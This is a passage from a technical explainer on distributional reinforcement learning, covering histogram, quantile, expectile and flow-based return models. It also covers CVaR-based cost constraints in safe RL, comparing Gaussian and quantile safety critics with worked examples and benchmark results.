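Another option is a *flow model*, which does not need a grid. It draws a random number from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and uses a trained network to transform it into a sample of the return. Many samples together approximate the full distribution.

*Flow Models for Unbounded and Geometry-Aware Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Alami C., Kaddah and colleagues, 2025) uses an invertible transformation that produces a number between 0 and 1, which the model stretches to the interval from −G to G. The range is therefore still bounded, despite the title, but the network learns a separate G for each state and action, so the designer does not have to choose one. On five Atari games, the better of two versions had a mean score of 407% of human performance, compared with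 330% for C51 and 525% for IQN, a quantile method. About 60% of its advantage over C51 came from a single game, Double Dunk, and training was slow and unstable.

In *Value Flows*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use *flow matching*, in which a network with no built-in range of returns moves each random number towards a return in small steps. They tested it on a simulated robot that opens and closes a drawer and a window, using the returns from 5,000 runs as the true distribution. C51 predicted several spurious peaks. The flow model's Wasserstein distance from the true distribution was a third of the best alternative's.

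A model that can represent any distribution may still learn the wrong one. In *Value Forcing*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that earlier flow models, including Value Flows, often collapse to a narrow peak. An agent with such a model could estimate the mean reasonably well and still predict almost no risk.

Zheng and colleagues trace part of the problem to how Value Flows applies the Bellman equation to partly transformed samples. Before the first step, the samples for the current state and the next state are both pure noise with variance 1. But the equation multiplies the next state's sample by γ, which reduces its variance to γ². They add independent noise with variance 1 − γ² to restore the total to 1 and reduce this noise to zero as the samples turn into returns. *Path-Coupled Bellman Flows for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had already described this conflict,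 but said that other parts of the Value Flows training objective mitigate it. The mismatch cannot explain every collapse, because the FlowCritic method also produced narrow peaks even though it applies the Bellman equation only to finished returns.

The test of the correction used one state from each of four simulated robot domains and 2,000 runs of a fixed policy from each state, half for training and half for testing. The corrected model had the lowest average Wasserstein distance in all four domains, and in two of them the distance was 81% and 89% lower than for the path-coupled method. This is good evidence that the model captures more of the spread, but the test covers only four states, and an average over all quantiles is a weak measure of accuracy for the worst 1% of returns.

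### Results on Atari games

C51 became well known for its scores on 57 Atari games. The table gives these scores on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player's score is 100%. The prioritised duelling agent, an improved DQN, was the strongest of the comparable earlier agents.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Games above human |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% | 24 |
| Prioritised duelling | 592% | 172% | 39 |
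| C51 | 701% | 178% | 40 |

C51 beat DQN on 50 of the 57 games without using any of the other improvements researchers had made to DQN. On the five games used for development, more grid points always gave better scores.

The mean depends heavily on one game, Atlantis. Bellemare and colleagues first reported a mean of 1,010%, because some Atlantis test games had run past the usual 30-minute limit. Enforcing the limit cut the Atlantis score from 22,824% to 5,199%, which alone lowered the mean over 57 games by 309 points. The median did not change, and C51's was only slightly higher than the prioritised duelling agent's.

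Histograms remain common in 2026. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as widely adopted and builds on two recent algorithms, SimbaV2 and BRC, that use C51's projection. *XQCfD* (2026), a method that uses existing data to learn faster, trains its critic the same way. But C51 does not help everywhere. When Dong and colleagues trained agents on fixed datasets, C51 succeeded in 2% of attempts at a group of tasks with two cubes, compared with 29% for FQL, which learns only the mean.

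### Why it helps an agent that uses only the mean

C51 and DQN both choose actions by their mean returns, so it is not obvious why learning a distribution should raise the score. Bellemare and colleagues suggested several reasons. The histogram might make learning more stable while the policy changes, its 51 probabilities might help the network learn useful features, and the cross-entropy might be easier to minimise than a squared error.

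Lyle, Bellemare and Castro (2019) tested such explanations in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. They gave identical experience to an agent that learns means and one that learns distributions, and checked whether their estimates of the mean ever differed.

With a table entry for each state and action, they do not. Suppose an agent's current histogram has a mean of 3 and its target, the histogram in the table above, has a mean of 4.564. With a step size of 0.1, the new histogram is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the target, so its mean is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4.564 = 3.156. Ordinary temporal-difference learning also gives 3 + 0.1 × (4.564 − 3) = 3.156. If both agents start with equal means and the grid covers every possible return, their means stay equal and the agents choose the same actions.

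The result also holds for some agents that estimate probabilities as weighted sums of features. It requires evenly spaced returns and a learning rule that adjusts the cumulative probabilities to reduce the squared Cramér distance. If the rule adjusts the probabilities of the individual returns instead, the means can differ. With a neural network, the means can differ under either rule.

The experiments broadly agreed with the proofs. In a 12 × 12 grid world, the ordinary agent and the one that adjusted cumulative probabilities performed identically. With fixed features, the ordinary agent learned faster than the distributional ones at balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a double pendulum. With a small neural network, C51 generally did better than DQN, although both eventually reached the same performance. C51's advantage appeared only with neural networks, so lower variance in the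 estimates cannot be a general explanation for its success.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021) object in *Intrinsic Benefits of Categorical Distributional Loss* that this analysis leaves out how different losses affect training. They split C51's loss into a part that depends on the mean and a part that matches the rest of the distribution. They show that, in an agent with a separate policy, the second part works like a bonus for exploring states where the learned distribution is still far from its target.

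Other evidence suggests that much of the benefit comes from the loss rather than the return distribution. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) kept the histogram and the cross-entropy but used the ordinary target, r + γ times the estimated mean, spread over about six neighbouring bars as a bell curve. This method, HL-Gauss, improved performance by 67% on a robot manipulation task and about doubled it when one network learned many Atari games. They attribute the gains mainly to better handling of noisy and changing targets.

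An HL-Gauss histogram does not measure risk. In the coin-flip process, the estimated mean is 1, so the targets are 0.5 and 1.5. The agent would learn two bumps around these values, whose width the designer chose, but the true distribution is flat from 0 to 2.

*Start Classifying* (2026) provides an even clearer case by applying HL-Gauss to language models that learn to solve mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The return has only two possible values, so its mean determines the whole distribution, and a 101-bar histogram can't hold more information about it than a single number. Yet the average success rate over five sets of competition problems was 18.7% with the histogram and 15.9% with an ordinary critic. A critic with only two bars reached 15.5%, so treating the task as classification was not enough by itself to improve the success rate.

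A high score is therefore no evidence that an agent has learned an accurate distribution. Suppose the histogram for every action put all its probability on the two grid points nearest the correct mean. The agent would play as well as one with perfect histograms, but every action would look almost risk-free.

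## Learning quantiles of the return, and why this is not exact

C51 learns probabilities for a fixed grid of returns, so someone has to choose the grid's range in advance. Quantile methods avoid this by learning the returns at fixed probabilities. However, the quantiles at one state cannot be computed exactly from the quantiles at the next states, so each update introduces an error, which can grow over a long task.

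### QR-DQN

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN. For each action, its network outputs N returns, called atoms, each with probability 1/N. The i-th atom estimates the quantile at level (2i − 1)/(2N). With N = 4, the levels are 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%; QR-DQN uses N = 200. Placing N equally weighted atoms at these quantiles gives the smallest possible Wasserstein distance to the true distribution.

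The network learns each quantile by minimising an asymmetric loss. For level τ, estimate θ and observed return z, the loss is

- τ × (z − θ) if the return is above the estimate
- (1 − τ) × (θ − z) if the return is below it

The table applies this loss at τ = 0.25 to the ten returns used earlier: −10, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12.

| Estimate θ | Loss from lower returns | Loss from higher returns | Total |
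|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 × 13 = 9.75 | 0.25 × 43 = 10.75 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 × 15 = 11.25 | 0.25 × 35 = 8.75 | 20 |
| 6 | 0.75 × 21 = 15.75 | 0.25 × 21 = 5.25 | 21 |

The best estimate is 4, which is the 25% quantile.

A learning agent sees one transition at a time. It forms a target by adding the reward to γ times an atom from the next state. If the target is above θ, the current estimate of the τ-quantile, the agent raises θ by τ times the step size. If the target is below, it lowers θ by 1 − τ times the step size. At τ = 0.25, upward moves are a third as large as downward ones, so they balance when one target in four falls below θ. In practice, the agent compares every atom at the current state with every target.

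Dabney and colleagues prove that these single-sample steps point in the right direction on average, unlike steps that minimise the Wasserstein distance directly. They also prove that, for a fixed policy, repeated exact updates converge to a unique set of atoms. On 57 Atari games, QR-DQN had a mean score of 915% of human performance and a median of 211%, compared with 701% and 178% for C51.

### IQN and reading off CVaR

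QR-DQN fixes its quantile levels before training. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) makes the level an input. Its network, IQN, receives a state and a number τ between 0 and 1, and outputs the τ-quantile of the return for each action. It converts τ into 64 cosine values, passes them through a small trained layer, and multiplies its state features by the result. During training, the agent draws random levels for the current state and the next one, and applies the quantile loss to every pair of levels.

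On six test games, IQN got most of the benefit with eight random levels on each side. With a single level, its long-run score was still about three times DQN's, although its loss had no more terms than DQN's. Across all 57 games, IQN's mean score was 1,019% and its median was 218%.

CVaR is easy to estimate with either method. With QR-DQN, the estimate is the average of the lowest αN atoms, or the lowest 20 of 200 for α = 0.1. With IQN, it is the average of the outputs at levels drawn uniformly between 0 and α. In the coin-flip process, the return is uniform between 0 and 2, so the τ-quantile is 2τ. Levels between 0 and 0.1 therefore give returns between 0 and 0.2, which average 0.1, the correct CVaR.

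Dabney and colleagues also had IQN choose actions by CVaR at α = 0.1. This raised the average score in two of the six games, Asterix and Assault, and lowered it in Q*bert and Space Invaders. They suggest that caution may help an agent stay alive longer, which earns more points in many games. Average scores do not show whether the lowest-scoring episodes improved.

One practical problem is that either network can output a 30% quantile that is lower than its 20% quantile. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) mentions later variants that enforce the correct order.

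### What Huber smoothing changes

The quantile loss has a kink where the estimate equals the return. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues suspected that this might hamper neural networks, so they replaced the absolute error in the loss with a *Huber loss*, which is half the squared error up to a threshold κ and grows linearly beyond it. With κ = 1, this smoothing raised QR-DQN's mean score from 881% to 915% and its median from 199% to 211%. IQN uses the same smoothing.

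But the estimate that minimises the smoothed loss is no longer a quantile. Gamble B pays 0 with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 3/4, so its 12.5% quantile is 0. With κ = 1, the upward and downward pulls on an estimate θ balance when

0.25 × 0.875 × θ = 0.75 × 0.125

which gives θ = 0.43. In a network with four atoms, the lowest atom is also the estimate of CVaR at α = 0.25. Smoothing therefore raises that estimate from the correct 0 to 0.43 and makes the gamble look safer than it is.

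How much the shift matters depends on the scale of the rewards. If B gave a return of 0 or 200, the lowest atom would still be 0.43, but an error of that size would hardly matter. The estimated tails are therefore more accurate when κ is small compared with the spread of the returns.

### Why moments are exact

Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, asked which summaries of the return an agent can compute exactly by working backwards. They call a set of summaries *Bellman closed* if the same formula works in every Markov decision process to compute them at the current state from their values at the next states, the rewards, the discount factor and the transition probabilities.

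The mean is Bellman closed on its own, but the variance is not. Suppose one next state gives a return of 0 or 2 with equal chance, and another, equally likely, gives k or k + 2 with equal chance. Each has a variance of 1, but the overall variance is 1 + k²/4. This depends on k, the distance between the two means, so the variance is closed only together with the mean.

The first K moments are closed for any K, by the same argument as for the second moment. The k-th power of the return expands to

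(R + γZ′)ᵏ = sum over m from 0 to k of C(k, m) × Rᵐ × γᵏ⁻ᵐ × Z′ᵏ⁻ᵐ

Here C(k, m) is the binomial coefficient. Given the next state, the average of each term is the average of a power of R multiplied by a moment of Z′. No term contains a power of Z′ higher than k, so the first k moments at the next states are enough.

The delivery robot's third moment illustrates this. At the ramp, the first three moments are 7, 130 and 100. The first move has a reward of −1 and γ = 0.9, so the third moment at the start is

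−1 + 3 × 0.9 × 7 − 3 × 0.81 × 130 + 0.729 × 100 = −225.1

The two possible returns, 8 and −19, give the same answer directly: 0.9 × 512 − 0.1 × 6,859 = −225.1.

### Why medians are not

Suppose that the next state is X with probability 0.4 or Y with probability 0.6, with no reward for the move and no discounting. The return from X is always 0. The return from Y has a median of 10 in both of these cases:

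| Return from Y | Overall distribution | Overall median |
|---|---|---|
| always 10 | 0 (40%), 10 (60%) | 10 |
| 10 (60%) or −5 (40%) | −5 (24%), 0 (40%), 10 (36%) | 0 |

In both rows, the medians at X and Y are 0 and 10 and the transition probabilities are the same, but the overall median differs, so no formula that uses only the medians at X and Y can be right in both cases.

Storing a few more numbers does not solve the problem. Suppose now that X and Y are equally likely. Y returns 0 with probability 0.6 and each of 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probability 0.1. X returns 0 with probability p and 10 otherwise. The overall median is 1 if p is 0.35, 2 if p is 0.25, 3 if p is 0.15 and 4 if p is 0.05. To compute the median in all these cases, an agent must store all of Y's possible returns, and Y could have any number of them.

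Cho, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Bellman Unbiasedness*, use this kind of construction to argue that no finite set of extra summaries can make a quantile closed. The argument works only if small changes in the returns make small changes in the summaries, an assumption they do not state. Without it, a single number could encode an entire distribution in its digits. No practical algorithm stores returns that way, so the conclusion holds for the summaries used in practice.

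Rowland and colleagues showed that a finite set of quantiles at a state cannot always be computed from the same quantiles at the next states. They gave two environments with the same quantiles at the next states but different quantiles at the start. Cho and colleagues object that this proof assumes quantiles combine linearly. That objection seems mistaken, because no formula, linear or not, can produce two different results from the same next-state quantiles.

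### The theorem on closed summaries

Many summaries are averages of some function of the return, E[h(Z)]. Moments have this form, with h(Z) a power of Z, as does the probability that the return falls below a threshold. Rowland and colleagues prove that, with discounting, the only finite sets of such summaries that are Bellman closed are the first few moments, or sets that carry the same information.

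Adding a reward shifts the return, so the set is closed only if every shifted copy of h is a weighted sum of a constant and the functions already in the set. A 1970 theorem by Engert shows that only powers of Z, exponentials of Z, and products of the two can satisfy this condition in a finite set.

Discounting then rules out the exponentials. Without discounting, exp(λ(R + Z′)) equals exp(λR) × exp(λZ′), so the average of exp(λZ) at one state follows from the same average at the next states. With discounting, the second factor becomes exp(λγZ′), so the agent would also need averages for λγ, λγ², λγ³ and so on, without end.

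Exponential utility can therefore also be computed exactly in undiscounted tasks. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that, without discounting, the averages of Zˡ exp(λZ) for every l from 0 up to some limit form a closed set.

C51's probabilities are also averages of functions of the return, but they are not equivalent to moments, so they are not closed either. Quantiles and extremes are not averages of this kind, so the 2019 theorem does not cover them. Cho and colleagues show that the minimum return is closed, because it equals the lowest value, over all possible rewards and next states, of the reward plus γ times the next state's minimum return. The maximum works the same way.

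The minimum return is hard to estimate from experience, though it might seem ideal for a cautious agent. At the top of the ramp, the robot's minimum return is −20. If the agent samples two outcomes and takes the lower as its estimate, the estimate is 10 with probability 0.81 and −20 otherwise, which averages 4.3. The estimate is too high whenever both samples miss the rare fall, and it is never too low, so the errors don't cancel.

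Cho and colleagues therefore also require that an agent can estimate the summary without bias from a fixed number of sampled next states. They prove that, with discounting, sets of moments are the only finite sets of summaries that meet both requirements, even if summaries other than averages are allowed.

A designer therefore has to choose between two kinds of summary. An agent can compute the mean and variance exactly, but they don't determine the tail, as gambles A and B show. Quantiles describe the tail, but computing a state's quantiles from those of the next state introduces some error. An agent that waits for complete returns can avoid this error by estimating their quantiles directly, but it learns more slowly and needs more data.

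### How large the error can be

The earlier robot example shows how small errors add up. The robot can earn up to 100 points, but before each point it has a 1% chance of a crash that ends the run. About 63% of its runs end in a crash.

Suppose an agent works backwards through this task with 40 atoms, the lowest at level 1.25%. At the last step, the return is 0 with probability 1% and 1 otherwise, so all 40 atoms are 1. One step earlier, the return calculated from these atoms is 0 with probability 1% and 2 otherwise, so all 40 are 2. At the start, all of them are 100, so the agent estimates a certain return of 100 and misses the risk of a crash.

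With 200 atoms, the lowest level is 0.25% and the estimate includes crashes. But if the crash probability were 0.2% per step over 500 steps, every atom at the start would be 500, even though about 63% of runs would again crash. C51's projection preserves the mean, so it would not make this mistake if its range were wide enough.

Marthe and colleagues give an upper limit on such errors for undiscounted tasks of H steps. Projecting a distribution onto N atoms moves it by at most Δ/(2N) in Wasserstein distance, where Δ is the range of possible returns. The Bellman update does not increase errors that are already there, so after H steps

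error ≤ HΔ/(2N) ≤ H²Δ_R/(2N)

where Δ_R is the range of the reward at one step. The error in CVaR at level α is at most 1/α times as large. Doubling the length of the task can therefore quadruple the error, while doubling the number of atoms halves the limit.

They tested this on a chain of 70 steps, each with a reward of 0 or 1 decided by a fair coin flip, using 1,000 atoms. The exact return distribution is easy to calculate because the return is the number of heads. The true Wasserstein distance grew as the theory predicts and was about half the theoretical limit. It closely matched the sum of the errors from the individual projections, so the errors mostly added up instead of cancelling.

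For CVaR, Marthe and colleagues used α = 0.1 and α = 0.25. The measured errors again grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, but they divided the limits by 5 to compare them with the errors on the same plot. At α = 0.1, the limit on the error is 70²/(2 × 1,000) × 10 = 24.5, while the true CVaR is about 28. The limit is therefore much more useful for describing how the error grows than for guaranteeing the accuracy of a particular estimate.

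Rowland and colleagues' limit for discounted tasks is weaker still. If rewards lie between −R and R, the average error over the N quantiles is at most

2R(5 − 2γ) / ((1 − γ)²N)

At γ = 0.99, with R = 1 and N = 200, the bound is 302. Returns can only lie between −100 and 100, so the bound rules out nothing at these values. The formula does imply that the average error goes to zero as N grows. However, the average error across all quantiles can be small even when the lowest few, which are the ones that matter for CVaR, are badly wrong.

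### Rebuilding a distribution from expectiles

Errors in the quantiles also affect the estimated mean. Rowland and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first gives a reward with an exponential distribution, which has a mean of 1 and a long tail of high values. The second gives 1.85 minus such a reward, which has a mean of 0.85 and a long tail of low values. With three atoms, the estimated means are 0.89 and 0.96, so an agent that maximises the estimated mean picks the second action, despite its lower true mean and long tail of low values.

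Researchers therefore tried *expectiles*, which generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median. The τ-expectile minimises the same asymmetric loss as the τ-quantile, but with squared instead of absolute distances, and the 50% expectile is the mean. Unlike a quantile, an expectile depends on how far the outcomes are from it.

Replacing the quantile loss with the expectile loss is not enough, because the variance then shrinks with each update. Gamble B has expectiles of 1, 1.5 and 1.8 at the levels 25%, 50% and 75%. If an agent treats these three numbers as equally likely returns, as QR-DQN does with its quantiles, the variance falls from 0.75 to 0.11. Taking expectiles of the three numbers at the same levels gives 1.26, 1.43 and 1.58, with a variance of only 0.02. After a few more updates, the agent treats the return as almost certain.

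The mistake is to treat summary statistics as outcomes. This fails for expectiles, because a distribution with atoms at 1, 1.5 and 1.8 does not have those values as its expectiles. The problem does not arise with true quantiles, because equally weighted atoms placed at the quantiles do have those quantiles.

Rowland and colleagues' algorithm, EDRL, adds a step to correct this:

1. It finds a set of equally weighted returns whose expectiles match the stored ones at the next state. For gamble B, the returns 0, 2, 2 and 2 would do.
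2. It multiplies these returns by γ and adds the reward.
3. It moves the expectiles at the current state towards those of the result.

They call the first step *imputation*. They tested it on a chain of 15 states in which each move forward succeeds with probability 0.95 and otherwise sends the agent back to the start. With the simple method, the expectiles collapsed towards one value, and the error grew with the distance from the goal and the number of expectiles. With imputation, the error stayed low. The same correction greatly reduced the error in Huber-smoothed quantiles, where a similar confusion arises.

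Learning expectiles is still not exact, because different distributions can share the same few expectiles and the algorithm has to pick one of those distributions. But EDRL learns the mean exactly if the 50% expectile is among those it learns. On the 57 Atari games, a version with 11 expectiles had a substantially higher mean score than QR-DQN with 200 quantiles. Rowland and colleagues suggest that the accurate mean is one reason, but they did not isolate its effect. Picking a distribution requires solving an optimisation problem for each update, which is one reason to keep the number of expectiles small.

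*Quantile Q-Learning* describes Jullien and colleagues' 2025 extension of IQN, which trains quantiles and expectiles together and provably converges to the true distribution as the number of levels goes to infinity.

### Better estimates of the mean

The average of the atoms is not exactly the mean, but when data is limited it can be a better estimate of the mean than ordinary temporal-difference learning gives. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) compares ordinary temporal-difference learning with a version that learns 128 quantiles and averages them. The test used nine small environments, a range of step sizes and 1,000 updates. Each method did better in some cases, and the amount of randomness in the environment was an important factor.

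The update rules may explain this. Suppose the estimated mean is 1, the step size is 0.1 and a rare event gives a target of −1,000. Ordinary temporal-difference learning lowers the estimate by about 100. Quantile learning moves each atom by at most 0.1, so the average of the atoms also moves by at most 0.1. Extreme targets therefore add much less noise to the estimate.

The same rule makes quantile learning slow when an estimate has to change by 100. It also means the lowest atom moves no further for a loss of 1,000 than for a loss of 10. If such large losses are rarer than the lowest quantile level, the atoms eventually settle as if those losses never happened, and the average of the atoms is too high however much data the agent collects.

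## A Gaussian and a quantile safety estimate compared

An estimate of CVaR can be wrong whether it is based on the mean and variance or on a set of quantiles, so experiments are needed to see which keeps an agent safer. The most direct comparison uses WCSAC, an algorithm that maximises reward while limiting the harm an agent does. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) estimated the harm with a Gaussian, and *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) added a version that learns quantiles.

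### Reward under a cost budget

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the agent receives a separate cost signal as well as the usual reward. The cost measures harm, for example by adding 1 for every step a robot spends in a hazardous area. In the standard form, the agent maximises its mean total reward while keeping its mean total cost within a budget d.

The designer then has to choose a budget, but not a penalty for each harmful event. Penalties are hard to set well. In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) trained simulated cars to turn and merge in traffic, with a penalty of 50 points for a collision. When they tried much larger penalties, such as 1,000 points, the cars became overly cautious and often did not attempt the manoeuvre.

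Many constrained methods are Lagrangian methods, which train the agent to maximise reward minus w times cost, where w is a *safety weight*. During training, they raise w when the estimated cost is over budget and lower it otherwise, but never below zero.

An agent can keep its mean cost within a budget and still exceed that budget in many episodes. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an episode has two steps and the budget is 1.95. At each step the agent can move, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, with a reward and cost of 0. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has a mean cost of 1.8, but in 81% of episodes it moves twice and exceeds the budget with a cost of 2.

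### How WCSAC works

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) builds on soft actor-critic, a common algorithm that learns from stored experience and gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions somewhat random, which helps it explore. WCSAC adds a *safety critic* that estimates the distribution of future cost, and it requires the CVaR of that cost to stay within the budget d. With α = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes must average no more than d, while α = 1 gives the ordinary constraint on mean cost.

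After each batch of stored transitions, the agent

1. updates its reward critic and its safety critic
2. computes the CVaR of the cost for its actions from the safety critic
3. adjusts the policy to increase estimated reward minus w times this CVaR
4. raises w if the CVaR is over budget, and lowers it otherwise.

In the Gaussian version, one network learns the mean cost and another learns the variance, using a Bellman equation like the one described earlier. A Gaussian formula then computes the CVaR from the mean and variance. Tang and colleagues introduced this design because they needed a CVaR for every state, action and risk level at every update, and found that sampling took too much computation. Their printed formula uses α where it should use the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution, so at α = 0.1 it multiplies the standard deviation by 0.74 instead of 1.755. WCSAC uses the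 correct formula.

The quantile version replaces both networks with an IQN and averages its upper quantiles to estimate the CVaR.

Both versions limit the discounted cost still to come from each stored state, but the designer's budget covers the undiscounted cost of a whole episode. Yang and colleagues convert the budget into a discounted limit by assuming that cost builds up evenly. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a budget of 25 becomes a limit of 2.5. Costs rarely build up evenly, so even a perfect safety critic would not guarantee that the worst episodes stay within budget.

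### A rare cost of 100

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example in which 90 of 100 episodes have a cost of 0 and the other 10 have a cost of 100. The mean is 10. The variance is 0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 90² = 900, so the standard deviation is 30. At α = 0.1, the Gaussian formula estimates the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes as 10 + 1.755 × 30 ≈ 63, but the true value is 100. If the budget were 80, an agent using the formula would accept this policy.

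The formula is not always too low:

| Level α | Gaussian formula | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34 | 20 |
| 25% | 48 | 40 |
| 10% | 63 | 100 |
| 5% | 72 | 100 |
| 1% | 90 | 100 |

At α = 50% the formula is too cautious, because a Gaussian assigns moderately high costs to many episodes that in fact cost nothing. The worst-case bound for a given mean and standard deviation would be exact at α = 10%, where it gives 10 + 3 × 30 = 100. However, it would also give 100 if the policy's costs really were Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation.

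These figures assume that the agent has learned the correct variance, which the training rule can prevent. Yang and colleagues define the loss as the squared difference between the target and estimated standard deviations. Suppose a single step decides the cost and the agent already knows the mean. Its variance target is then 0² − 10² = −100 after an episode with no cost and 100² − 10² = 9,900 after one with a cost of 100. Because −100 has no real square root, the agent has to replace it with something like zero. The loss is then smallest when the estimated standard deviation is the weighted average of the two square roots, 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 99.5 ≈ 10, instead of the true 30. The estimated CVaR drops to about 27.

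Another option is to model only the tail. In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that a Gaussian fitted the tail of measured costs poorly. They instead fitted a *generalised Pareto distribution*, which has one parameter for scale and one for how slowly the tail fades, to the costs above a threshold. A theorem justifies this shape for many distributions when the threshold is very high, but they set the threshold at the mean cost, where the theorem guarantees little. In the example above, every cost over the threshold exceeds it by exactly 90, so a smooth tail would again be wrong.

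### The spy games

Yang and colleagues designed two small games to test how much the shape of the cost distribution matters. A spy goes on up to 100 missions and chooses a risk level a, between 0 and 1, for each. Each mission leaves traces (the cost), drawn uniformly between 0.5a and 1.5a, and yields information (the reward), drawn uniformly between −0.25 + a and 0.75 + a + 0.5a². At a = 0.2, for example, 100 missions cost about 20 and earn about 46.

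In the first game, the budget is 25 and every spy completes all 100 missions. The total cost is a sum of many independent amounts, so its distribution is close to Gaussian. In the second game, the budget is 15 and a spy has to retire after five missions unless the average reward so far is above 0.15. The cost distribution then has two peaks, one at low cost for the spies who retire early and one at high cost for the rest.

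The researchers trained small networks for 30,000 steps and tested each final policy on 10,000 episodes. At α = 1, both versions of WCSAC came close to the budget in both games. At α = 0.1, both met the limit in the first game, and the quantile version used more of its budget. In the second game, only the Gaussian version exceeded the limit.

They then repeated the test at other risk levels, with five training runs for each. In the second game, the Gaussian version was safe for α between 0.7 and 1 but became increasingly unsafe as α fell below 0.7. The quantile version was safe at every level, but as α fell, it became more cautious than necessary and its results varied more.

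Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the Gaussian shape, which can underestimate the CVaR. That explanation does not fit the published rules of the game. Even a spy who always chooses a = 0 has a 77.5% chance of passing the check, and higher values of a raise that chance, so the high-cost peak contains most of the spies. If 80% of them finish with a cost of 15 and the others with almost nothing, the mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 6. The Gaussian formula then gives a CVaR of 22.5 at α = 0.1, well above the true value of 15, which should have made the agent too cautious. Errors in the learned mean and variance are a more likely cause. The result still favours the quantile version, but it is weak evidence about the Gaussian shape.

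### Simulated robots

Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks in which robots move around a flat area with hazards. In 2021, Yang and colleagues trained the Gaussian version and several other agents on two tasks, one with fixed hazards and one with randomly placed hazards, with a cost budget of 15. They trained each agent three times and ran 300 test episodes on the task with fixed hazards. An agent with a limit on its mean cost stayed within the budget, with a mean of 14.3, but the mean over its worst tenth of episodes was 141.8. The Gaussian version with α = 0.1 reduced the mean cost of the worst tenth to 14.3, just within the budget, but its return was −0.43, compared with 0.27 for the agent with the mean limit.

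The Gaussian version succeeded here even though the costs were far from Gaussian. Its mean cost was 1.4, so nearly all of the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

The 2022 tests included two harder tasks. In PointGoal, a simple robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazardous areas and a fragile vase. In CarButton, a car-like robot presses the right button while avoiding hazards, moving objects and the wrong buttons. The budget was 25 in both. Yang and colleagues trained each agent ten times, for 4.5 million steps, and ran 1,000 test episodes. "Worst half" in the table is the CVaR at α = 0.5.

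| Task and estimate | Trained at α | Return | Mean cost | Worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, Gaussian | 1 | 23.1 | 40.4 | 61.2 |
| PointGoal, quantile | 1 | 15.5 | 23.4 | 28.7 |
| PointGoal, Gaussian | 0.5 | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 |
| PointGoal, quantile | 0.5 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 |
| CarButton, Gaussian | 1 | 11.5 | 65.0 | 80.9 |
| CarButton, quantile | 1 | 1.4 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
| CarButton, Gaussian | 0.5 | 7.1 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
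| CarButton, quantile | 0.5 | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

The quantile version met its cost limit every time, and the Gaussian version never did. Meeting the limit greatly reduced the return, especially in CarButton, where the quantile agent at α = 0.5 had a return of 0.6, compared with 21.4 for an agent without a cost limit. In a third, easier task with a cost limit of 8, both versions met the limit at α = 0.5, and the Gaussian version had the higher return.

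The Gaussian shape can't be the main reason for these failures. At α = 1 the formula uses only the learned mean, not the variance, and the Gaussian version still went far over budget. At α = 0.5 in PointGoal, the worst half of its episodes had an average cost of 38.3 and the better half 36.2, so the costs were hardly spread out and typical episodes were over budget too.

Yang and colleagues found that the Gaussian version's safety weight quickly settled at a low value, as if the policy were already safe. They suggest that learning quantiles improves exploration and avoids overfitting.

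### When the safety weight depends on the critic

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) describes how such a failure can sustain itself. WCSAC sets its safety weight from the critic's own estimate. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the weight stays low and high costs are penalized only lightly. The paper's method instead sets the weight from the CVaR of costs in recently completed episodes, so the penalty keeps rising as long as the actual costs are over budget. The policy still relies on the critic to identify dangerous actions.

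They also show that if a quantile critic's quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, its CVaR is off by at most δ/√α. With δ = 5 and α = 0.1, the bound is 15.8, which is large for a budget of 25.

A quantile critic can also exceed its cost limit in practice. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) trained the quantile version at α = 0.5 on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with shorter episodes and a cost limit of 10. The worst half of episodes averaged a cost of 14.3 in one task and 25.8 in the other. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising CVaR computed directly from quantiles. A version that rewrites CVaR as an ordinary average with an adjustable threshold reduced these costs to 9.0 and 13.0.

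Caution can also stop an agent from finding a safe solution. McCarthy and colleagues tested the quantile version in a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long route always has a cost of 4. The budget was 5 at α = 0.05. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route has a mean cost of 4.7, which is within budget, but its CVaR is 20, so the agent should take the long route. It learned to do so in only six of ten training runs. With a 10% chance of a guard, only three of ten agents learned to take the long route, and the others got stuck without taking either route.

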